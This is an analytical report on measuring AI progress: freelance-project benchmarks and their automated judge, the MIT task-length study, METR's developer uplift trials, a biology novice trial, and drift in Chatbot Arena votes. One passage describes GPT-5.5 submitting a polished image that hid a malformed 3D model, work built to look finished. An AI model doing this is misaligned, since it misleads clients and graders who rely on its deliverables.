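Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same new setup, except that the Center gave Fable 5 a larger budget because it costs more per token. The 7.5-point difference between them is therefore mostly due to the model. The 5.8-point difference between Manus and Opus 4.8 combines the effects of better models and better software. If the new setup helped every model equally, it could explain at most 5.8 points of the 13.3-point rise, or 44 percent.

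A critic that sends work back probably doesn't help every model equally, because it is useful only to a model that can fix the faults. So Fable 5 may have gained more from the critic than an older model would have, and it might have scored well below 10 percent in the October setup. The only direct comparison of harnesses is from 2025, when GPT-5 scored 0.8 percent in one and 1.7 percent in another, a difference of two projects.

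The July leaderboard doesn't include any of the October models in the new setup. Running GPT-5 in that setup would cost at most $12,000 at $50 per project, plus grading, and would show how much the software contributes. Until someone does this, the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent measures progress in whole systems. That is the right measure for a client deciding whether to buy a system, but it overstates how much the models alone improved.

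### An automated judge

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center set the pass mark so that the judge matched the human pass rate of 3.3 percent on four earlier agents. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25 percent for human graders, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 percent.

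If the Center had switched to the judge after Opus 4.6, its record would have jumped from 4.17 to 18.8 percent, and more than two-thirds of the jump would have been a series break. But the judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it could help testers decide which new models to grade by hand.

The Center thinks the judge fails because it can't operate professional software well enough to find hidden faults. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge that looked only at the picture would miss the fault in the model. A hurried human might too, and graders for the Remote Labor Index are asked to spend no more than 20 minutes on each comparison.

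### Waves and tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, covers much more of the economy but sets simpler tasks. It examines whether AI takes over work suddenly or gradually. In a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, and later do the same on longer tasks. In a "rising tide", they improve on tasks of all lengths at about the same time. Success falls more steeply with task length in a crashing wave than in a rising tide.

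The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. GPT-4 selected tasks where a language model could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time, and GPT-5 turned them into concrete, self-contained cases of about 150 words. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words.

The graders were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each scored answers from five models on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. The graders did not know that AI had written the answers. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. After discarding 43 percent of the original data for poor quality and collecting replacements, the team had 60,845 evaluations of 6,648 tasks.

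Across all models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, 49.7 percent at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. The fitted equation gives these rates for frontier models scoring at least 7.

| Time a person needs | Models from spring 2024 (arithmetic) | Models from summer 2025 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
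| 15 minutes | 65% | 76% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 71% |
| 11.5 hours | 53% | 65% |

The gain is nearly the same in every row, as expected from a rising tide. By contrast, larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as the tasks got longer.

METR's results look more like a wave, with success falling steeply as tasks get longer. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their equation to METR's data, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08, compared with 0.27 in their own data. A success rate of 60 percent would therefore fall to 34 percent on METR's tasks and to 53 percent on theirs. They suspect that the kind of task explains the difference, since METR's are mostly well-defined software and research problems. Success on the Remote Labor Index's projects doesn't fall with length, which supports them, although most models score so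 low on it that a slope would be hard to see.

The design of the MIT study may also flatten the curve. When a job takes a person a week, much of that time is often spent finding information and dealing with other people. In the study, the prompt contains the information, and the answer has to fit in 700 words. This probably makes long tasks easier relative to short ones than they are in an office. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their cases can't capture this kind of work.

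The flat curve makes this study's doubling time misleading, because a flatter curve shortens it even when success rates improve no faster. The time horizon doubles every 2.7 months, which seems faster than METR's 89 days. The doubling time in years is 0.301 × slope ÷ yearly gain in log-odds, which is 0.301 × 0.308 ÷ 0.411 for the frontier models. With METR's slope of 1.08 and the same yearly gain, it would be 9.5 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates, which is 7.9 to 10 points a year.

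If that progress continues, they project success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most of these tasks by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The projection also assumes the curve keeps its shape near 100 percent, where the study has very little data.

### What the larger sample changed

An earlier version of the study appeared in March 2026, with less than a third as many evaluations.

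| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Evaluations | over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Fall in log-odds per tenfold length | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Yearly gain in success rate | 8 to 11 points | 7.9 to 10 points |
| Doubling time of task length | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Job families where success clearly falls with length | about a quarter | about half |
| Projection | 80 to 95% by 2029 | 88 to 97% by 2030 |

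The main conclusion held. The yearly gain barely changed, but the doubling time fell by more than a quarter, which is another reason to distrust the doubling time. The larger sample helped most with the 22 job families, where it revealed slopes that had been too uncertain to detect in March.

Nearly all of the difference between the March and July projections comes from moving the target date from 2029 to 2030. At the July version's rate of progress, one more year would raise March's 80 to 95 percent to about 86 to 97 percent.

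The curve may have flattened between March and July more because graders began seeing answers in random order than because tasks were added. Graders saw the five answers in a fixed order until 4 February and in a random order after that. The log-odds fell by 0.36 in the 12,640 fixed-order evaluations and by 0.24 in the rest. If the March version included all the fixed-order evaluations, they made up as much as three-quarters of its data but only a fifth of July's.

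None of the differences between the two versions shows progress in AI. The newest model in the study is from August 2025, so the July figures were almost a year out of date as a measure of the state of AI.

### Why one study finds 2 percent and the other 65

The two studies report very different success rates for models of the same age. GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed 1.7 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The MIT equation gives frontier models of that summer a 65 percent success rate on tasks of 11.5 hours, the median length of those projects. Neither the age of the models nor the length of the work can explain the gap.

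Part of the difference between the MIT study and the Remote Labor Index comes from the standard each uses. In the MIT study, raising the standard from "just good enough" to "better than an average worker" cuts the overall success rate from 60 to 27 percent. The Remote Labor Index requires work as good as a particular professional's, which the graders can see. The MIT graders had to imagine a manager's reaction and saw only answers from other models, and it is easier to accept a passable answer without a better one to compare it with.

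But a wide gap remains even under the strictest MIT standard, so the tasks must matter more than the standard. An MIT task requires a page or two of text, while a freelance project may require a 3D model, a video and a set of drawings that all show the same building. Among the AI deliverables graded in 2025, 35.7 percent were incomplete and 17.6 percent had corrupt or unusable files, problems that rarely occur in a short text.

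The selection of tasks widened the gap further. The MIT team kept only tasks on which AI was likely to save time, and the Remote Labor Index left out writing projects that AI could already do. Neither number therefore measures the share of all work that AI can do. The MIT figure covers written tasks for which someone has already gathered the information, and the freelance figure covers complete projects with a lot of design work. Researchers would need surveys to find out whether workers want AI to do either kind of work.

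### Whether the graders' standards stayed the same

The MIT study largely avoids the problem of graders' standards shifting between waves. Workers graded the answers of all 41 models between September 2025 and July 2026, so a change in standards between 2023 and 2025 can't explain why the newer models did better. Workers in 2023 might have rated the older answers differently, but judging every model by the standards of one period is the right way to compare their capabilities.

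The Remote Labor Index adds models in rounds and seems to carry over old scores without regrading the work. Manus, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same scores on the July leaderboard as in the original paper. If new graders had graded those 1,200 deliverables again, at least one score would probably have changed. The professional's deliverable for each project stays the same in every round, which gives graders a fixed point of comparison, but they could still become more or less tolerant of small faults.

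More lenient grading could explain some of the rise between October and July, but not most of it. It could explain the whole rise only if the October graders would have failed 32 of Fable 5's 38 successful projects.

The risk grows as AI work improves. The graders' training covered faults typical of AI work in 2025, such as unreadable text in images, and newer models may make subtler ones. Mazeika and colleagues expected their graders to agree less often as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. That would make the grades more accurate, but it would also change the grading method partway through the series.

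In the MIT data, raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 lowers the log-odds of success by 0.42, about as much as a year of progress raises them (0.41). If graders in a later round were one point harsher, their scores would hide a full year of improvement. Votes on unchanged models suggest that people do judge AI answers more harshly over time.

Stored deliverables from earlier rounds could serve as anchors if graders marked them alongside the new ones without knowing which were which. The Remote Labor Index's graders already also compare pairs of AI deliverables for the same project, and comparing an old one with a new one doesn't depend on where the graders set the pass mark. Regrading Manus's 240 deliverables in full would take about 137 hours, with three graders per deliverable and the 2025 average of 11.4 minutes per grading.

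## Repeating a trial of people working with and without AI

The freelance projects and office tasks in the previous section test what AI produces alone, but most workers use AI as a tool. The most direct way to measure what the tool adds is a randomised trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) contains 33 guidelines for such trials, which some researchers call human uplift studies. Uplift is the gain people get from having AI.

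When researchers repeat a trial, the work people do without AI is the baseline. The models change between waves, but a programmer without AI should work about as fast in 2026 as in 2025. The baseline works only while people agree to work without AI, and when METR repeated its trial of software developers, many were no longer willing to.

### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects and had spent an average of five years on them. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Between February and June 2025 the developers completed 246 tasks,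 136 of them with AI allowed. The tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The order of these steps matters. Some earlier trials measured productivity by the lines of code or the number of changes that developers submitted, and AI can raise both without any more work getting done, for example by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks before the coin flip and measured the time each one took. They define the effect of AI as

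S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

S is positive if tasks took longer with AI and negative if they took less time. METR's later report uses the same sign convention but calls the result a "speedup" either way, so "a speedup of −18%" means 18 percent less time, not a slowdown.

In the first trial, S was +19 percent, with a confidence interval from +2 to +39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the AI group had slightly harder tasks by chance. Becker and colleagues therefore used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty.

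The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent. The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could generally tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

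Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, which makes it harder for AI to help. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions.

### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

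Percentage changes are awkward to compare across the two trials because they can't simply be added. If the time a task takes falls by 50 percent and then rises by 100 percent, it is back where it started. Logarithms of the time ratios can be added, so the table gives them alongside the percentages.

| Developers | Time with AI compared with time without it | Time ratio (arithmetic) | Log of the ratio (arithmetic) | Interval on the log scale (arithmetic) |
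|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | 19% more (2% more to 39% more) | 1.19 | 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.33 |
| Second trial, 10 returning | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) | 0.82 | −0.20 | −0.48 to 0.09 |
| Second trial, 47 new | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.09 |

The time returning developers needed with AI, relative to working without it, was 31 percent lower than in the first trial (0.82 ÷ 1.19 = 0.69). For new developers it was 19 percent lower. If we treat METR's intervals as 95 percent intervals and the estimates as independent, the 95 percent interval for the ratio between the trials is 0.50 to 0.95 for returning developers and 0.66 to 0.98 for new developers.

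The second trial doesn't show that AI saved time, because both of its intervals include zero. But the results suggest that the effect of AI changed between the trials, since chance doesn't easily explain either of the two changes.

Other differences could explain some of the change. The 19 percent comes from all 16 original developers, including 6 who didn't return, and the 10 returning developers may have had better results with AI from the start. METR has published the data from both trials, so anyone could compare those 10 with their own earlier results. The new developers had different projects as well as newer tools. In the first trial, AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well, so adding smaller and newer projects would probably have improved the result even with the same models.

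### Why METR distrusts the new data

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. The main reason is that more developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part also told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

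Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. Six are repairs to old code, where AI helps a little, and four are new features, where it helps a lot.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six repairs | 24 | 21.6 | 10% less |
| Four new features | 16 | 4 | 75% less |
| All ten | 40 | 25.6 | 36% less |

If the developer submits all ten tasks, the trial should show a saving of about 36 percent. If the developer doesn't want to write the new features by hand and submits only the repairs, it should show 10 percent. The coin flip is still fair, and 10 percent is correct for the six repairs, but it's much too low for the developer's work as a whole. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

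Repeating the trial can then hide progress completely. Suppose that a year earlier AI didn't help with repairs and cut the time for each new feature from four hours to three. The developer had no strong reason to hold back any tasks, so the first wave included all ten and found a saving of 10 percent (36 hours instead of 40). The later wave also finds 10 percent, although the real saving has grown to 36 percent.

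METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the true effect. This assumes that AI really does help more on the tasks developers hold back. The first trial is a reason for some caution, because the developers there were wrong about whether AI helped them at all. Still, someone who expects a task to take 2 hours with AI instead of 20 without it is unlikely to be wrong that AI saves time. The estimate is probably biased downwards, but the data don't show by how much.

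METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks developers became more selective mainly because they had higher expectations of AI, and partly because of the lower pay. The trial can't separate these effects because both expectations and pay changed between the waves. Keeping the pay at $150 would have ruled out pay as an explanation.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Unlike withholding tasks, this happens after the coin flip, so it makes the two groups of tasks unequal. If developers give up mainly on the longest tasks, the no-AI average covers mostly shorter ones, and AI looks less useful than it is. Adjusting for the forecast times corrects for this only if the abandoned tasks were as hard as the developers had expected.

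Recording time was also difficult. A developer can start an AI agent on one task and work on another while it runs. If the agent takes an hour and the developer logs that hour for both tasks, it is counted twice. This again makes AI look slower than it is, and the error grows as people run more agents at once.

### Other designs

METR is considering six alternatives, three of which keep the random assignment. The simplest is a shorter and more intensive experiment, possibly at higher pay. It would address the cause of the problem, since people who won't give up AI for months may agree to do so for a week. But as AI gets faster, tasks done without it become relatively more expensive. The developer's 20-hour task would cost METR $1,000 without AI at the second trial's rate and $3,000 at the first's, compared with $100 or $300 with AI allowed.

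METR could also give everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) had already used this design. It asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Becker and colleagues cite its 56 percent speedup but object that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled code in the model's training data. Keeping the task fixed should make repeated studies easier to compare, but current agents could probably write the whole server alone, so a new wave would mostly measure the time people take to type the request.

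The third option is to assign developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would have less reason to pick their tasks strategically, but people who refuse to do half their work without AI would be even less willing to do all of it that way. METR also expects less precise estimates. A trial of 57 people would compare about 28 developers with 29 others, so differences in how fast people work would add a lot of noise. In METR's design, each developer works under both conditions, which cancels most of those differences.

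The shorter trial with higher pay seems the best of these for tracking change, because developers still work on their own tasks and each developer's work with AI is still compared with their work without it. With little extra effort, METR could improve the trial by asking developers to list the tasks they hold back and make the same forecasts for them as for the others. METR still wouldn't know how long those tasks really take, but it could estimate how much work is missing and whether the share is growing from wave to wave.

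METR could also use evaluations of AI agents, questionnaires, or observational data such as records of people's work with AI. None of these requires anyone to work without AI, so people's refusal to do so can't distort the results. But evaluations of agents, including the time horizon, don't measure what happens when people use them, and questionnaires and observational data only give estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI.

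### What METR has done since

METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research updates, contained no third developer trial as of 22 November 2026. METR has mostly worked on the methods that don't need a group working without AI.

A week before it reported on the second trial, METR (2026) published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own staff working with Claude Code. A language model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and METR divided this by the time the person had spent. Staff appeared to work 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats this as a rough upper limit on the real gain, because people use AI mainly where they expect it to help and do some tasks only because AI has made them quick. The model also usually estimated longer times than people did, though METR checked this against only 34 human estimates.

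The person with the highest figure kept more than two agents running on average, while the others averaged about 1 to 1.5. A trial that times one task at a time would miss any gain from running agents in parallel, which is another reason to think the second trial underestimated the effect.

METR (2026) explained in May why even a perfect trial has no single right answer. In its example, an engineer writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes a day. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 percent. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50 percent. The gain in the value of the work normally lies between the two. If each code change instead took five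 hours without AI and one hour with it, the range would widen to between 67 and 200 percent.

Developers choose their tasks knowing what AI can do. As their habits change, the tasks they choose for a repeated trial shift from the work they did before AI towards the work they do with it. The measured effect can therefore grow partly because the tasks have changed, while the withheld tasks push the estimate down.

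In the same month, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. On one question, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

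The survey figure for March 2025 overlaps in time with the first trial. The 16 developers in that trial thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent, or that they worked 1.25 times as fast, which is close to the 1.3 that survey respondents remembered. Their measured speed was 0.84 times (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overestimate by the same factor, their figure of 2 times for 2026 would drop to about 1.3. This is only an illustration, since the two groups differ, the respondents were asked about value instead of speed, and nobody has measured whether people's overestimates have changed since 2025. But it shows how much interpreting a survey depends on a trial, and the last trial that METR considers reliable tested models from early 2025.

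The sample is another weakness because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR plans to question the same people again, which would show whether the predicted 2.5 times matches what they report in 2027, but not whether either figure is accurate.

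Another approach is to infer uplift from output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps only with that, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. He lowered this to about 2.5 to allow for some of the code being less useful. He adds that some of his colleagues disagree.

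The first trial also raises doubts about this calculation. Its developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. If Anthropic's staff write 1.83 times as many lines for the same result, the eightfold increase is really 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model gives about 2 times. The formula also assumes that people divide their time sensibly between coding and other work, but developers in the first trial misjudged whether AI saved them time.

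### A laboratory trial and its date

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had much less trouble keeping a group without AI. Like Becker and colleagues, they put the date of the models in the title. They tested whether language models help people with almost no laboratory experience do work that could be misused to help produce a dangerous virus. For eight weeks from June to August 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on five tasks that model the process with a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

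Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success four times rarer or more than twice as common. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40 and 19 percent, and with so few successes the trial could detect only a very large effect. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

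This trial assigned people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI, a design METR fears would drive developers away. It worked well here, with 64 people in each group attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The researchers supplied the laptops and blocked AI on those used by the internet group. The novices also weren't used to doing laboratory work with AI, so they didn't have to give up a tool they relied on. Trials may therefore be hardest to repeat where AI is already part of the work, as in programming.

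The AI models used in the trial changed during its eight weeks. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The trial therefore tested the frontier models available that summer rather than any single model, and another team couldn't reproduce exactly the same mix. This problem is worse for longer trials. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, points out that a trial can take two years or more, by which time the model may no longer be available.

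The result still shows what novices achieved with the models of mid-2025 after four hours of training in using them, but it doesn't put a limit on what novices could do with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Even at the time, Hong and colleagues warned against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The models in the study often gave wrong genetic sequences, a weakness that newer models may well have overcome. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. That reason may hold for longer, at least until AI can demonstrate such work as well as videos do.

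The internet group's success rate of 6.6 percent should stay accurate longest, because it doesn't depend on any model. Experts had disagreed about how well novices would do without AI, and the next trial can use this rate to decide how many people to include. If its groups are the same size as before, 17 successes with AI and 5 without would be clear evidence of an effect, but 8 and 5 would not.

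Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposed in a METR (2026) post repeating such trials every six months, or running one continuously and recruiting new participants as new models appear. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. He expects later trials to go faster, and adding another model costs little once participants are in place.

Newer evidence comes mostly from outside the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer, a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote a laboratory plan with either Reflection's own model or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that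 neither model offered material help, but this is weak evidence because the sample was small and included a significant outlier. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

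## Votes on models that never changed

The studies of paid work couldn't show whether people judge AI more strictly over the years. Measuring this requires models that stay the same while many people judge them for months. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on pairs of AI answers, has collected such judgments since 2023, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

### How Chatbot Arena works

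Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the voting procedure on the site they built in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same marking scheme, and a comparison only requires them to pick the better answer.

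The site later became LMArena and then Arena. By 2026 it had more than 5.5 million votes on text answers, according to *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk by Arena staff member Gostev (2026).

Visitors who vote for one of the answers or for a tie give a relative verdict, comparing the two answers with each other, while those who vote "Both are bad" give an absolute verdict, judging the answers against whatever standard they have in mind.

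The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking players by their wins and losses. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

This is the item response formula again, with an opponent in place of a task. The 10 and the 400 only set the units, which come from the Elo scale used in chess.

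Suppose model A wins 64 percent of its battles with B, and B wins 76 percent of its battles with C. A is then 100 points above B, and B is 200 points above C. Even if A and C have never been paired, A should be 300 points above C and beat it 85 percent of the time. The site can therefore rank hundreds of models without pairing each with every other. This works only if all the battles test the same thing. If A beat B mainly on jokes and B beat C mainly on computer code, we could learn little from the 85 percent about how A and C compare on either.

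### The same two models, month after month

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the site's public log of votes to test whether people's standards had changed. They kept only battles between 106 frozen models, 33 with dated names and 73 with published weights, and excluded 23 aliases, such as gemini-pro. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

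The models on the site improved so much in that time that a model from the August 2024 battles would be expected to score 78 percent against one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4 percent of battles in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024, though the share fell as low as 13.8 percent in between. If people had kept the same standards and asked the same kinds of questions, rejections should have become much rarer by August 2024.

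Chen and colleagues use a simple model of how a voter reaches a verdict. The voter perceives some level of quality in each answer and has a threshold for what is acceptable. If neither answer reaches the threshold, the voter chooses "both are bad". Otherwise, the voter picks the one that seems better.

Suppose a voter sees answers worth 5 and 6 out of 10. With a threshold of 4, the voter picks the 6. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both, although the 6 is still the better answer. The voter would also reject both if the threshold stayed at 4 but they read more carefully, noticed more faults, and rated the answers 2 and 3. Chen and colleagues count both changes as becoming pickier and can't distinguish them with their data. Rejections can also rise for reasons unrelated to the voter's standards, such as harder questions.

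To measure the change, they compared each pair of models only with itself:

chance of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own level, so the arrival of better models can't affect β. The estimated rise is 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. The average share over the whole period was 17.1 percent.

The long-run rate is probably somewhat lower than 1.71 points a month. Voters cast 92 percent of these votes in 2024, and half the votes were on pairs that people had judged over about two months or less. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately, the share was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, or 1.2 points a month. The share also rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month, for pairs that people judged over at least six months. The paper's annualised rate of about 21 points is therefore too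 high for a one-year forecast.

The increase is clear even without a regression. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes both between May and October 2023 and between February and August 2024. The share of rejections rose in every one, and the average rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. If the share in each pair had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all fourteen rising would have been about 1 in 16,000. This overstates the evidence a little because some pairs share a model. The effect isn't limited to models that were already weak, since one pair was gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, two of the strongest models of 2023.

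### The ranking barely moved

The extra rejections replaced decisive votes, meaning votes for one answer over the other. The share of decisive votes fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. When people chose an answer in 2024, they picked the stronger model's as often at the end as at the start. The stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, and the interval for its total change over the 2024 data runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points. Rejections rose by about 14 points over the same months.

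The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level in the first few months, when there were few votes and few models, and it did not fully recover. Voters' relative verdicts were therefore stable only from about December 2023 on. Because the share pools many pairs of models, changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

Ratings can change even when each model keeps winning the same share of decisive votes. Chen and colleagues count each "both are bad" vote as half a win for both models. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 36 percent of all votes are ties or rejections, it scores 61 percent overall, which puts it about 75 rating points ahead. If ties and rejections rise to 50 percent, its score falls to 58 percent and its lead to about 58 points, although it still wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. When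 Chen and colleagues left out ties, the ratings for the whole period were almost the same, but a leaderboard that counts rejections this way would show the gaps between models narrowing as voters became pickier.

### The same voters and the newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because the first buyers tend to be enthusiasts and later ones are harder to please. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who had used the site over at least a month. Compared with their own earlier votes, these voters became more likely to reject both answers, by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, but this estimate is based on only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

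Newcomers also became harsher. Among voters casting their first recorded vote, the chance of rejecting a given pair rose 1.25 points with each month of later arrival. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than one in May 2023. Newcomers could hardly have learned this on the site, so they probably arrived with higher standards, perhaps from using other chatbots.

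Voters who had just seen a strong model weren't harsher in their next battle. Chen and colleagues explain the drift with a theory from the 1960s that people judge things against a reference built from everything they have experienced. The finding fits this theory, because one more good answer would barely move such a reference. But the data don't include what voters had used elsewhere. The quality of the models on the site also rose almost in a straight line with time, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of anything else that grew steadily over those months.

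The log also identifies voters only by a scrambled version of their network address, so people in the same office or household may count as one voter, and someone who votes at home and on a phone may count as two. Some apparent newcomers were probably regular users on a new connection, which would make newcomers look more like everyone else. The evidence that individual people became harsher is good but not conclusive. A panel study, in which known people rate the same answers again, can test this more directly.

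### Harder questions, changed models or a changed website

If the voters didn't change, something else must have made the answers look worse, most likely the questions, the way companies ran the models, or the website. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis 28 times, varying the votes or the controls. They found the rise every time, at between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month, and it was statistically significant in all but one case.

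| Votes or controls used | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Controls for the question's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy English questions without follow-ups | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Questions that many people asked | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models with published weights | 2.12 | 0.29 |
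| Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Last week of the data left out | 1.56 | 0.17 |

The most serious rival explanation is that users started asking harder questions, because this fits most of the other results. Harder questions could make both answers inadequate more often without changing which one is better, and both regular users and newcomers could have started asking them. The best evidence against this explanation is the rise of 1.30 points on easy questions, which is three-quarters of the main estimate.

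The public log doesn't include the text of questions or answers, though, so the controls rely on labels that a language model assigned. These controls explain only about 2 percent of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded features of the questions would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the rise. But this ratio depends on how much of the variation a complete description of the questions could explain. If it could explain 10 percent, the ratio falls to 2.7. Repeated questions would be the natural test, but the log doesn't identify individual questions, and the estimate for repeated ones is too uncertain to use.

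A company can also run a frozen model differently, for example by changing its hidden instructions or limiting the length of its answers. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this by testing whether the length of each model's answers stayed stable, and only 8 of 40 models passed. Answers from Llama 3 70B, whose weights never changed, grew 5.9 percent longer each month, which could be due to different settings or different questions. Among models that passed the test, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, about two-thirds of the main estimate of 1.71. These were also mostly better models from particular months, so the lower figure doesn't prove that changed settings caused the rest of the rise. A safer estimate of the drift is 1 to 1.5 points a month.

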